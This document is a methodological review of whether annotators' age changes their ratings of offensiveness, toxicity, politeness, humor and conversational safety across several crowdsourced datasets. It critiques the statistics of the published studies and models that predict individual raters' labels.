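D3, one of the two datasets in the GRASP analysis, is the same dataset as D3CODE. Both have 4,309 raters and 4,554 comments, and their rater counts match for every age band in every region. Davani and colleagues also publish the same index for each region, rounded to two decimals. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more out of 5 as offensive when calculating the index.

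| Age band | Raters | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 2,019 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 1.068 |
| 30–50 | 1,495 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.850 |
| 50 and over | 795 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.999 |

The results for ages 18–30 and 30–50 are significant after correction, but the differences are tiny in practice. If 30% of verdicts were "offensive", two people aged 30–50 would agree 61.7% of the time, and a person aged 30–50 would agree with someone outside that age group 62.4% of the time. For ages 18–30, the figures would be 62.8% and 62.5%.

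The index of 0.850 means people aged 30–50 agree less with each other than with people outside their age band. So they don't share a distinct view, and knowing that someone is 40 does little to predict which comments that person will find offensive. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that an index below 1 points to systematic disagreement that the grouping doesn't capture. Less careful or less consistent rating would also lower the index.

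The square-root rule gives a rough check on whether the age bands see comments differently. Based on the published figures, in-group agreement among everyone outside the 30–50 band should be about 0.113. If the 30–50s differed from everyone else only in consistency, cross-group agreement would be √(0.089 × 0.113), or about 0.100. The published figure is slightly higher, at 0.104. For the youngest band, the predicted and published values are both 0.107. The two significant results may therefore show only that younger adults rate a little more consistently than people aged 30–50.

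Another GRASP measure gives some support to a real difference. It compares each group's most common verdict with the most common verdict among everyone else. The two matched less often for ages 18–30 than for artificial groups, and more often for ages 30–50. Both results are significant after correction. Perhaps the youngest raters judge somewhat different comments offensive, which would fit the hint in D3CODE's regional averages that they give higher ratings.

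The age pattern also varies by region. The next table compares each regional age group with all other raters, whatever their region or age. Asterisks mark results that are significant after correction.

| Region | All ages | 18–30 | 30–50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab countries | 1.174 | 1.070 | 1.040 | 1.060 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 1.043 | 0.634 | 0.601 | 0.614 |
| Latin America | 1.152 | 1.216 | 0.747 | 1.157 |
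| North America | 1.307* | 1.215 | 1.024 | 1.016 |
| Oceania | 1.145 | 0.932 | 1.255 | 0.699 |
| Sinosphere | 1.002 | 1.029 | 0.405* | 2.225* |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.361* | 1.365* | 1.137 | 1.299 |
| Western Europe | 1.222* | 1.402* | 0.923 | 1.120 |

Raters aged 30–50 have an index below 1 in only four of the eight regions. The lowest value is in the Sinosphere, and China may be part of the reason. Davani and colleagues found that Chinese raters gave unusually low scores and mostly belonged to this age band, so the Sinosphere's 30–50 group probably mixes two sets of raters who score quite differently. But this can't explain the result for the whole band, because by a rough calculation the band's index would still be about 0.83 without any Sinosphere raters.

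The index of 2.225 for Sinosphere raters aged 50 or over is the highest in the study, and Prabhakaran and colleagues use it to argue for recruiting such groups. The figure looks fragile. The group's in-group agreement (0.137) isn't significant by itself, and the index is high mainly because cross-group agreement is so low (0.061). There were also few pairs of raters to compare. Raters worked through about 130 batches of 35 comments, and two people can be compared only if they had the same batch. If the group's 104 raters were spread randomly over the batches, they would form only about 40 such pairs.

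### Generations in DICES-350

For DICES-350, the safety dataset in which every rater judged every conversation, Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant age result.

| Group | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.966 |
| Millennial | 0.189 | 0.179 | 1.052 |
| Gen X or older | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.975 |
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.071 |
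| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.916 |
| Asian | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.872 |
| Black | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.063 |
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Multiracial | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.916 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.908 |

Only the Latine index reaches p < 0.05, and it does not remain significant after the correction. Differences by ethnicity are clearer when raters are also grouped by gender. White men's index of 1.262 remains significant after the correction, but Asian women's index of 0.540 does not. Each of these groups has only nine people. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not report combinations of age and ethnicity because some of those groups were too small.

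To decide which traits matter most when recruiting raters, they compare each trait's highest index (1.052 for age, 1.071 for gender and 1.139 for ethnicity). As in the POPQUORN comparison, this method favors the trait with the most groups, here ethnicity, whose groups are also the smallest. They conclude that a mix of ages may be less crucial for this task than a mix of ethnicities and genders.

That conclusion is weakened by the fact that the test would miss quite large differences. The 57 women in the data outnumber the raters in any one generation, and even their index of 0.916 is not significant. The index's correction for chance also removes differences in how often groups say "unsafe". All three generations could therefore have an index near 1 even if Gen Z raters called far more conversations unsafe than older raters did, as Homan and colleagues concluded.

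The generation labels in the GRASP paper's table of raters are also a problem. The table adds up to 34 Gen Z, 28 millennial and 42 Gen X or older raters. Aroyo and colleagues recruited only 31 people in the oldest group and kept 27 after quality checks, so 42 is impossible. The millennial count is correct, which suggests that someone swapped the other two labels for some ethnic groups. If the mistake also affected the analysis, the Gen Z and Gen X results each mix the two generations.

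### Polarized ratings

Low agreement can mean that ratings are scattered or that raters have split into two camps. Apunim (for "aposteriori unimodality"), a measure released in February 2026, is designed to separate these cases and to link the camps to groups of raters. It starts from a bar chart of the ratings of one text. If the bars get shorter and then rise again as you move away from the tallest one, there is a second camp. Polarization is the largest such rise from one bar to the next, divided by the height of the tallest bar. It is 0 if there is a single peak and 1 if raters split evenly between two scores with an unused score between them.

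The next step compares a rater group with random groups:

apunim = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random)

P_group is the average polarization of the ratings within the group, and P_random is the same average for randomly chosen raters. The developers applied this measure to four datasets, but used only the answers about unfair bias from the two DICES datasets. The table shows the three datasets that sort raters by generation. Asterisks mark results that are significant after a correction for multiple tests.

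| Dataset | Gen Z | Millennial | Gen X or older |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | +0.064* | −0.004 | −0.047* |
| DICES-350 | −0.007 | −0.006 | +0.019 |
| Sap and colleagues | −0.015 | +0.019 | +0.019 |

In the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, the 25–34 age band has a significant value of +0.032, and the other five are within 0.01 of zero. So age is linked to polarization in DICES-990 and for one band in the toxicity data, but not in the other two datasets. Even the DICES-990 values are small. If polarization in random groups averaged 0.50, it would be 0.53 among Gen Z raters and 0.48 among the oldest.

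By the formula, a positive value means that the group is more divided than random raters are, but the developers interpret it as meaning that members agree with each other and disagree with outsiders. The ethnic results for DICES-350 fit the formula better. Asian raters have a positive value (+0.066) and Black raters a negative one (−0.043), and in the GRASP analysis Asian raters agreed with each other less than Black raters did. The DICES-990 result therefore probably means that Gen Z raters were more divided about bias than random raters were, and the oldest raters were less divided.

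Even then, the result might reflect a difference in average ratings. The DICES questions have only three answers, presumably ordered No, Unsure and Yes. If 75% of a group say No, 10% Unsure and 15% Yes, polarization is (15 − 10)/75, or 0.07. If the shares are 60%, 10% and 30%, it is 0.33. A group that says Yes more often will look more polarized as long as most of its members still say No. Gen Z's positive value could reflect the same tendency to object more often that Homan and colleagues reported, using data that included DICES-990.

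The two DICES sets could have given different results because only DICES-990 included raters in India. If its Gen Z raters were more evenly split between India and the US than its older raters were, differences between the countries would make Gen Z look more polarized.

The developers estimate that reliable results also need about 20 raters per text. The datasets of Kumar and colleagues and of Sap and colleagues have five or six, which often leaves one or two people in an age band. In DICES-990, about 15 Gen Z raters and 16 of the oldest judged each conversation. DICES-350 had 56 and 31, which makes it the best dataset for measuring polarization within generations, but it is one of those with no age result.

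The developers tried a reshuffling test like the one in GRASP but found it too slow. They seem to draw new random groups for each text instead, which removes the clustering present in the real groups. Aroyo and colleagues count only 31 Gen Z raters in DICES-990, so a few with unusual rating habits would affect the results for many conversations. The statistical significance of the DICES-990 result is therefore probably overstated.

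## Which texts and which raters show age differences, and why

Age can matter for some texts or some people even when all age bands give the same average rating. Maurer and colleagues found three such interactions: between age and hateful words in POPQUORN, between age and politics in Measuring Hate Speech, and between age and living in Egypt in D3CODE. They call their analysis exploratory. They searched hundreds of possible effects in each dataset instead of testing a few predictions made in advance, so all three need confirmation from new data. The paper shows the sizes and intervals of these interactions only in charts.

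### Hateful words in POPQUORN

The youngest POPQUORN raters gave much the same offensiveness scores whether a comment had few hateful words or many. The older the raters were, the more their scores rose with the share of hateful words. Some invented scores show how this can leave the averages equal:

| Raters | Few hateful words | Average share | Many hateful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
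| Oldest | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Both groups average 2.0. In a regression with this interaction, the age coefficient is the age difference for a comment with an average share of hateful words. That difference is zero here.

Taken literally, the invented scores mean that older raters are milder than younger ones about comments with few hateful words. This would be hard to establish in the real data, because the model's prior pulls an uncertain age coefficient towards zero, which pushes the age bands together at the average comment. If older raters gave hateful comments higher scores than younger raters did, and all other comments the same scores, the model could still show them as milder about the others. Maurer and colleagues ask whether age groups also react differently to implicit hate speech, which attacks people without openly hateful words, but they did not test this.

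An interaction between age and text is easier to detect than an average age difference, because each rater's usual level cancels out. Given the spread estimated earlier for POPQUORN, the difference in average ratings between the youngest and oldest bands has a standard error of about 0.15 points. The difference in how strongly the two bands react to hateful words has a standard error of only about 0.04 points per standard deviation of the word measure. The model does not allow for variation in these reactions among people of the same age. If they varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the standard error would rise to about 0.06.

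"Hateful words" is also a loose description. Maurer and colleagues counted every word that appears in at least one of four word lists, then divided the count by the length of the comment. One list has categories for animals, plants and occupations, since their names can serve as insults. In one of the paper's examples, a word in the comment "Well, they are likely filthy rich..." is listed as related to moral defects. The measure therefore mixes slurs and swearing with words that are often harmless, and a single listed word can give a short comment a high score.

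Younger raters are also sometimes more offended than older ones. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a comment that calls women's studies "dumb" and tells someone to stop defending their degree. Raters aged 18–24 and 25–29 scored it 5, while most raters aged 50 or over scored it 1. Another comment, "Still not as scary as autism", got two scores of 5 from people aged 18–24 and mostly 1s from people aged 45 or over. Neither comment contains a slur, so both would fit the idea that younger people react more to what a comment implies.

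These examples are weak evidence for it, though, because Mehrotra and colleagues chose them to illustrate age differences, and in each case one rater in their fifties also gave a 5. POPQUORN has about nine ratings per comment and ten age bands, so some bands are usually missing. About 60% of comments probably have no rating from anyone aged 60–64.

### Politics and country

In Measuring Hate Speech, ratings fell with age among conservatives and rose with age among liberals, and both trends were steepest at the political extremes. Maurer and colleagues call this a strong effect. The statistical evidence for it is firmer than for the interaction with hateful words, because a rater's age and politics stay the same across comments, so the rater intercepts account for the clustering of ratings by rater.

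This pattern is hard to explain by anything that affects all older people alike. If older people were unfamiliar with online slang, or more easily shocked by it, older liberals and older conservatives should differ from younger people in the same direction. Political labels may be more informative about older people, whose views have had longer to settle. A 25-year-old and a 65-year-old who both choose "very conservative" may also mean different things by it.

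Another result from the same model shows how such an interaction can arise by accident. Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to comments with many misspellings, slang terms or non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues found that more Hindu raters than usual had happened to receive the comments with many such words, and had tended to rate them as not hateful. They attributed the result to how the study assigned comments to raters. The age and politics result doesn't depend on a few unusual comments in the same way, but it may depend on small groups of raters, such as very conservative older people.

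The D3CODE result is the least informative of the three. The model compares every country with the United States, so the interaction means that the age trend among raters in Egypt differs from that among American raters. Maurer and colleagues do not report the direction of the difference. The data cover 21 countries, which makes 20 such comparisons, and any of them might have stood out by chance. D3CODE has about 205 raters per country on average, so each of the two half-samples that Maurer and colleagues analyzed would have had about 100 Egyptians spread over three age bands. Of all the effects that met their criterion in at least one half-sample, only about half met it in both.

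### Humor and offense

Older people also seem to find jokes more offensive, and to enjoy them less when they do. In *Don't Take it Personally*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) analyzed 202,369 ratings of 10,000 short texts by 1,821 American raters aged 18 to 70. 2,000 of the texts were jokes from an online collection. Each joke mentioned a common target of hate speech, such as women or a religious minority, and half made the target the butt of the joke. The other 8,000 came from humorous and serious Twitter accounts.

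Raters first said whether a text was meant to be funny. If they said yes, they scored its humor from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it". They then said whether the text would offend many people or targeted a group just for being that group (general offense), and whether it hurt them personally or on someone else's behalf (personal offense). If they answered yes to either question, they scored that type of offense from 1 to 5. Meaney and colleagues excluded texts that raters had labeled as not humorous, which left 121,622 ratings of 6,918 texts for the main analysis.

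Across all ages, humor scores had a correlation of −0.13 with general offense and −0.19 with personal offense. Higher offense scores went with slightly lower humor scores, but humor shared less than 4% of its variation with either offense measure. The correlations were weakest at ages 18–25 and became steadily stronger up to ages 56–70, a trend that was much clearer among women than among men. Meaney and colleagues plot the correlations for each age band but print only the overall values, and they report no test of whether the bands differ by more than chance.

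Age may have less to do with this trend than it seems. The two youngest bands gave lower offense scores, so their scores probably varied less, which tends to weaken a correlation. The correlation could therefore grow with age even if being offended spoiled a joke equally for everyone.

The data support some of the age differences in scores better than others. Raters aged 41–70 gave fewer low scores for general offense than expected, and those aged 56–70 were the most likely to give a 5. For personal offense, the two youngest bands gave lower scores than expected and the oldest band gave higher ones. Meaney and colleagues tested these differences with chi-squared tests, which treat ratings as independent, even though each person contributed about 67 of them. If ratings clustered by person as strongly as in POPQUORN's offensiveness task, the test statistics would be about 17 times too large.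 The table shows the effect of correcting the statistics for clustering. With this many categories, a statistic must exceed about 25 to be significant.

| Rating | Published chi-squared | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Humor, including "I don't get it" | 240 | 14 |
| General offense | 541 | 32 |
| Personal offense | 1,387 | 83 |

On this assumption, the data still support both age differences in offense, most clearly the one in personal offense, but not the age difference in humor. Even the difference in personal offense is small, with a measure of association of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

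It is also uncertain whether older raters are more likely to report not understanding a joke. People aged 56–70 were the most likely to choose "I don't get it", and people aged 26–40 the least likely, but this result comes from the same test as the humor scores. When Meaney and colleagues analyzed only the 2,000 texts from the joke collection, they found no significant age difference. They report a test statistic of 0.0012 and a p-value of 0.06, which cannot both be right, because a statistic that small would give a p-value close to 1.

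### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed several reasons why older and younger people might rate texts differently. Some involve how people feel about a text, while others involve only how they use the rating scale or who takes part in the study. The table lists the pattern expected from each.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Less exposure to online language | Older raters misunderstand more comments, and differ more on slang than on ordinary prose |
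| Different norms about swearing | Age differences are largest for texts that contain swearing |
| Birth cohort | The line between stricter and milder raters stays at the same birth year in later studies |
| Habit of choosing high numbers | Older raters score higher on every scale, whatever it measures |
| Habit of agreeing | Older raters answer Yes more often to any question |
| Habit of choosing extremes | Older raters use both ends of the scale more |
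| Unusual older panel members | Age differences change with the way a study recruits people |

### Online language and swearing

Pei and Jurgens found that people over 60 gave higher offensiveness scores, while Kumar and colleagues found that younger people more often judged text toxic. Researchers have explained both results by older people's unfamiliarity with online language. Either explanation is plausible, since someone who doesn't know a phrase may take a friendly insult seriously or miss a real one. But because unfamiliarity could explain either result, these findings give little support for it as the cause.

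If comprehension explains the age differences, the clearest prediction is that older people will misunderstand more. Older raters did report this slightly more often in D3CODE and perhaps in the humor study, although the youngest raters in that study were, surprisingly, not the least likely to be confused. A general difficulty with reading is unlikely to be the reason, so any problem would have to be with online language in particular. In another part of POPQUORN, 459 people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and were scored from 0 to 1. People over 60 scored within 0.01 of the youngest band, and people aged 50–54 scored 0.12 higher than that band.

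Lack of exposure may explain the politeness ratings better, but here the youngest raters would be the ones who lack it. The emails came from Enron managers, and 18- to 25-year-olds have spent the least time in offices. If they read short, businesslike emails as rude, they would give lower politeness scores than everyone else, and age would make little difference after the first few years of work. The POPQUORN coefficients roughly fit this pattern, but nobody has tested whether office experience is the reason.

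Pei and Jurgens cite two studies for their suggestion about swearing. A 2012 book by Kristy Beers Fägersten supports their point that young people don't swear in front of their elders, and a 2017 study by Michael Gauthier and Adrien Guille supports their claim that younger people use stronger swearwords. Both points are about how people talk. A student who never swears in front of his grandmother may be right that she would mind, but this doesn't show how she would rate a stranger's comment on Reddit.

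POPQUORN gives the best evidence for this explanation, since its older raters' scores depended more on hateful words. The humor study gives some evidence against it. Meaney and colleagues looked at the 40 texts on which each age band's general offense score differed most from the other three bands' scores. The texts that the youngest people found unusually offensive were more often aggressive, meaning they contained violence or racial slurs. Among older people, offense had less to do with aggression and covered a wider range of topics.

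The two results may not conflict, because someone can object to every swearword and still care less than a younger person about a slur. The 40 texts are also uncertain evidence, since each age band's average for a text comes from only about five people, and the largest gaps among thousands of texts are partly due to chance. A proper test would count swearwords and slurs separately, but the word count in POPQUORN combines them. Differences in swearing norms would also explain little of the politeness results, because work emails rarely contain swearing.

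### Rating habits

People differ in how they use a rating scale, whatever the question. Some tend to agree or say yes, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and some tend to choose the ends of the scale, which is called extreme responding. Maurer and colleagues point to survey research showing that people's answers also change with the number of options and their labels, so a tendency that affects one dataset may not affect another.

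In POPQUORN, raters over 60 gave higher scores than the youngest band for both offensiveness and politeness, which a preference for high numbers would explain. That preference doesn't explain the results of the humor study, where the same people rated both offense and humor. The older bands gave higher offense scores, but people aged 26–40 gave the highest humor scores. A preference for high numbers should have raised the older bands' humor scores too. Older raters in POPQUORN may still have had this preference, but the humor study shows that older people can give higher offense scores without it.

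Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, explains the age differences even less well. If older people said yes more readily, they would have labeled more texts in the joke collection as humorous, but Meaney and colleagues found no significant age difference there (p = 0.07). The tendency should show especially clearly in the DICES safety questions, because a single Yes makes a conversation unsafe, but Homan and colleagues' uncertain estimate is that older raters gave fewer unsafe verdicts.

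Extreme responding is harder to dismiss, because it could produce the interaction between age and hateful words by itself. If a younger and an older person feel the same about two comments, one mild and one hateful, the younger one might rate them 2 and 3, while the older one, who prefers the ends of the scale, rates them 1 and 4. The older person's ratings then depend more on hateful words, although both people are equally offended.

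If extreme responding were the whole explanation, older people's scores should also depend more on every other feature that makes a comment offensive. In POPQUORN, words with negative sentiment also predicted higher scores, but Maurer and colleagues found no interaction between these words and age that met their criterion. This is only slight evidence against extreme responding, because their method removes weak effects and may have removed a real one. The humor study also counts against it, because people aged 56–70 gave more 5s for general offense but fewer low scores, whereas extreme responding would have produced more scores at both ends of the scale.

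### Birth cohorts and online panels

One set of ratings cannot separate age from birth cohort, but comparing datasets from different years might. If cohort were the cause, the dividing line between stricter and milder raters should stay at the same birth year, but it differs across three datasets. In the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, published in 2021, the line is at age 35, or a birth year of about 1986. In the humor study it is at about age 40, or a birth year of about 1981, and POPQUORN's offensiveness scores jump at age 60, or a birth year of about 1963.

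These lines don't fall at the same age either, so the comparison doesn't favor ageing over cohort as the explanation. The studies asked different questions about different texts, and the direction of the age difference varies. The datasets are also too close together in time, dating from about 2019 to 2023. In four years a cohort ages by less than one of POPQUORN's five-year bands, a shift that would be hard to see even if the questions were identical.

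Meaney and colleagues found that their youngest raters took less offense than their oldest at the jokes in their study. They note that this contradicts the popular claim that people born after 1995 are the most easily offended. It doesn't show that people grow more sensitive with age, because the oldest raters may have been just as easily offended at 20.

Older members of online panels probably spend more time online than most people their age, so a study that recruits from these panels could underestimate any age difference that comes from unfamiliarity with online language. Because age interacts with politics, recruitment could even reverse the result. Suppose that older liberals rate comments 0.2 points higher than younger liberals do, and older conservatives rate them 0.2 points lower than younger conservatives do. Older people will then rate comments 0.04 points higher overall if 60%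 of every age band is liberal, but 0.04 points lower if 40% is.

None of the datasets seems to include a comparison group recruited offline, so the size of this problem is unknown. Comparing Kumar and colleagues' Mechanical Turk raters with POPQUORN's Prolific raters would not show how large it is, because the two studies also used different questions and comments.

### Explanations the data cannot separate

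Analysts could test some of these explanations with existing ratings. Kumar and colleagues recorded whether each rater uses online forums. If exposure to online language causes the difference between younger and older raters, adding forum use to the regression should shrink it. In POPQUORN, analysts could look only at comments that almost everyone finds harmless. Older people who habitually choose high numbers should score these comments higher too, while people who are merely more sensitive to offensive language should not. The test would miss a weak habit, because most people give such comments the lowest score.

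Other explanations cannot be tested with any existing dataset. None follows the same people long enough to separate ageing from birth cohort, or shows how older people who never join online panels would rate the same texts. Unfamiliarity and swearing norms are also hard to tell apart, because both can make an older person react more strongly to a crude comment. One 70-year-old may give it a 5 because she rarely sees such language, while another may see it every day and give it a 5 because she still thinks it is wrong. To separate the two, a study would have to ask raters how often they see such language and how acceptable they think it is, then have them rate comments with and without it.

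## What a rater's age adds to predicting ratings

If older and younger people rated texts very differently, a model given the text and the rater's age should predict that person's ratings much better than a model given only the text. In the one study that compared a model given correct ages with a model given shuffled ages, age made no significant difference. Some studies report better predictions from whole demographic profiles, but much of that gain may come from the model using the profiles to identify individual raters.

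### A significant difference can predict very little

In an invented example, 100 younger and 100 older people each rate the offensiveness of the same comment once, from 1 to 5.

| Group | Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 | Gave 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 1.88 |
| Older | 35 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 10 | 2.38 |

The averages differ by half a point, about as much as the widest age gap in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. Each person gives only one rating, so there is no clustering, and the gap is clearly significant at about 2.9 standard errors. But the ratings overlap so much that you could pair each of 84 of the younger people with a different older person who gave the same score.

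Age explains 4% of the variation in these ratings. If a model can predict fractions, predicting each age group's average instead of 2.13 for everyone reduces its typical error from 1.24 to 1.22 points. Age doesn't help a model that has to predict each person's exact score, because its best prediction is still 1 for everyone, which is right for 50 younger and 35 older people.

In real data the share may be smaller. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the variation between ratings of the same text each demographic trait explains. No single trait explained more than 2.6% in POPQUORN, 1.7% in DICES or 6.2% in D3CODE. These figures are upper limits for age, since the highest figure in each dataset may belong to another trait.

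Small group differences can still be useful when little else is known about a rater. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that raters over 30 called 2.5% more comments toxic than younger raters. The paper proposes using such differences as a starting guess about how harsh a rater is when that person has given too few ratings to tell.

### Classifiers trained on one age group's labels

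In an early study, *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) tested whether the age of the people who label a classifier's training data matters. They used Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labeled as personal attacks or not. Because the five age bands were uneven in size, they merged them into two, under 30 and over 30. For 8,478 comments that at least six people from each group had labeled, they made three sets of labels: one from six younger raters, one from six older raters and one from three of each. They trained 20 classifiers on each set and tested them on other comments with all three kinds of label.

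They scored the classifiers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of comments flagged as attacks that the raters also called attacks) with recall (the share of the raters' attacks that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test labels | Trained on under-30 labels | Trained on over-30 labels | Trained on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
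| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.860 |
| Over 30 | 0.833 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| Mixed | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.879 |

Classifiers trained on older raters' labels beat those trained on younger raters' labels on every test, even when the test labels came from younger raters. This may be because the older raters were more consistent. Their in-group agreement was 0.50, compared with 0.47 for the younger raters. If the two groups had differed only in their standards, the classifiers trained on younger raters' labels should have done better at predicting younger raters' labels.

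The table contains weak evidence that the two age groups apply different standards. On average, the classifiers scored 0.862 on labels from the age group whose labels they were trained on and 0.846 on labels from the other group. This difference of 0.016 is small, but the corresponding differences for gender, first language and education are all below 0.008.

Al Kuwatly and colleagues report a p-value of about one in 100 million for the difference between the two age groups' classifiers. Their test treats each training run as a separate observation, with 20 runs per group, so training more classifiers would shrink the p-value without adding any raters. They also did not compare classifiers trained on two random groups of raters, which would show how large a difference can arise when raters are not grouped by age.

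### A model with a layer for each age band

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, built age into a model that predicts ratings. The ecological fallacy is to assume that a person behaves like the average member of a group. The study used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 of the raters in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. Its baseline model has a shared part that processes the comment and a separate output layer for each rater, trained only on that person's ratings.

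They then added a layer for each age band between the two parts, so that all raters aged 25–34, for example, share one layer. As a control, they trained the same model after shuffling raters among the age bands. The two versions are the same size, so any advantage of the unshuffled one should come from the correct ages.

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic comments, as a percentage.

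| Age band | Baseline | Correct age bands | Shuffled age bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| 45–54 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| 55–64 | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| 65 and over | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

None of the differences is significant, and the shuffled bands did slightly better than the correct ones in four of the six rows. The largest gain from correct ages over the baseline was 1.4 points, for people aged 65 and over, but it comes from only 119 raters, and scores for that band varied by about two points between runs.

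The baseline already learns from about 17 ratings by each person, so age can improve its predictions only by adding information that those ratings don't provide. If these raters' personal levels vary as much as those in POPQUORN's offensiveness task, 17 ratings capture about 84% of the variation in those levels. The result therefore suggests that age adds little once a model has some of a person's own ratings, but age might still help predict ratings by someone new.

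### Demographic profiles that identify individuals

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, to predict individual ratings in five tasks, including both POPQUORN tasks and DICES-350. They tested it on raters who were in the training data and on raters who were not. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's ID number, the rater's age, gender, race and education, or all five. The four demographic traits always appeared together, so the study has no result for age alone. It shows the fine-tuned models' scores only in charts.

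The four traits improved predictions in all five tasks when the same people had rated other texts in the training data. The raters' identification numbers improved predictions much more, and adding the traits as well made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The traits seem to have substituted for the rater's number. In the offensiveness task, for example, only one rater was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. A model trained on about 35 ratings by such a person can learn his habits and link them to his description without learning anything about Black men, people in their sixties or college graduates.

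Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing raters who had unique profiles with raters who shared common ones, such as the 17 White women in their fifties with a college degree. The traits improved predictions mainly for raters with unique profiles and gave no consistent gain for the others. In POPQUORN, age probably accounts for much of what distinguishes individual raters, because it divides them into more groups than gender or education does.

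The failure with new raters is limited evidence against an age effect. The offensiveness model was trained on 183 people, or about 23 per age band. Given the spread estimated earlier for POPQUORN, the difference between two bands of that size has a standard error of about 0.17 points, so even a real gap of 0.2 points would be hard to learn. The sentiment task had 1,036 training raters, but all were aged 50 or over, so there were no young people to compare them with.

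### Gains from fuller profiles

Zhang and Çöltekin's April 2026 paper, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reaches a more favorable conclusion about demographics. It uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. Each rater's profile combines age with gender, race, education, politics, sexuality and several other traits. The model converts each profile into a list of numbers (a vector), then moves the vectors closer together when raters gave a comment the same label and further apart when they disagreed. It combines a rater's vector with the comment's text to predict that rater's label.

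The table compares this model with a text-only model, using three standard programs for converting text into numbers. The scores are F1 for the hateful or toxic label.

| Text program | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with profile | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

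Zhang and Çöltekin base their main conclusion on the first row, where the gains are very large. With the other two programs, the hate speech gain almost disappears and the toxicity gain falls to between 0.03 and 0.04. The text-only model is also at a disadvantage in every row, because it was trained on majority labels while the profile model was trained on individual ratings. Part of the gain may therefore come from the training labels instead of the profiles.

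The F1 scores need a further comparison. A program that called every comment hateful would score 0.598 on the hate speech test, and one that called every comment toxic would score 0.618 on the toxicity test. The text-only model in the first row did worse than that on both tests, so it is a poor baseline. (Zhang and Çöltekin also plot results that don't depend on how readily a model gives the label, and the profile models still come out ahead of the text-only model in the first row.)

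The profiles may also have identified individual raters, as they did in *Beyond Demographics*. The test comments were new, but the published counts imply that all but at most one of the 2,263 raters in the hate speech test, and at least 66% of those in the toxicity test, also appear in the training data. The profiles include so many traits that many are probably unique to one rater. Zhang and Çöltekin do not report a control that shuffles whole profiles among the raters. A shuffled profile can still identify a rater but no longer describes that person, so any gain that remained would come from identification.

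They have no model with age alone, but they do measure how strongly age shapes the finished vectors. In the toxicity data, the 50 raters with the vectors nearest to a given person's were in that person's age band 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 2.0 times in the hate speech data. These figures are weak evidence that age predicts ratings. Age was part of each profile from the start, so two people of the same age should have close vectors even if age has no effect on ratings.

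The paper also gives scores by age band, though these come from the full profile. In the hate speech test, F1 rose from 0.662 for raters aged 25 and under to 0.778 for those aged 66 and over. This doesn't show that age helped more with older raters, because F1 tends to rise when people call more comments hateful, and the older raters may have done so.

Zhang and Çöltekin argue that the 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues found no gain because 20 or so ratings per person are too few to train a separate output layer. They may be right, since a similar model scored lower than the profile models in their own tests. But if those layers learned little about each person, an age layer shared by hundreds of people had more room to improve predictions. The 2025 study used no separate layers and still found almost no gain for new raters. The April paper makes a reasonable case for combining traits,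 but the combination includes politics and, for toxicity, religion, so age could contribute little even to a genuine gain.

### Language models as raters

Some researchers ask a language model to rate the texts and then check whose ratings are closest to the model's. Schäfer and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closest to younger raters on POPQUORN's offensiveness task. They found no such trend for politeness, where the estimated change in distance between the model's and raters' ratings was 0.00 per year of rater age for both models.

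Other models differ in which age group's ratings they match best by default. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on both POPQUORN tasks and on ratings of how intimate tweets are. Without demographic information, the models matched White and college-educated raters best, and men and women about equally. Age was the only trait on which the models differed, mainly between those with instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, and those without it.

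It is less clear whether stating an age in the prompt makes the ratings more like those of people that age. Schäfer and colleagues measured how far a description of the rater moved each model's score from its default. Claude's politeness scores moved by an average of 0.16 points for descriptions of people aged 18–24 and 0.26 points for people over 65. GPT-4o showed no such trend, and neither model showed one for offensiveness.

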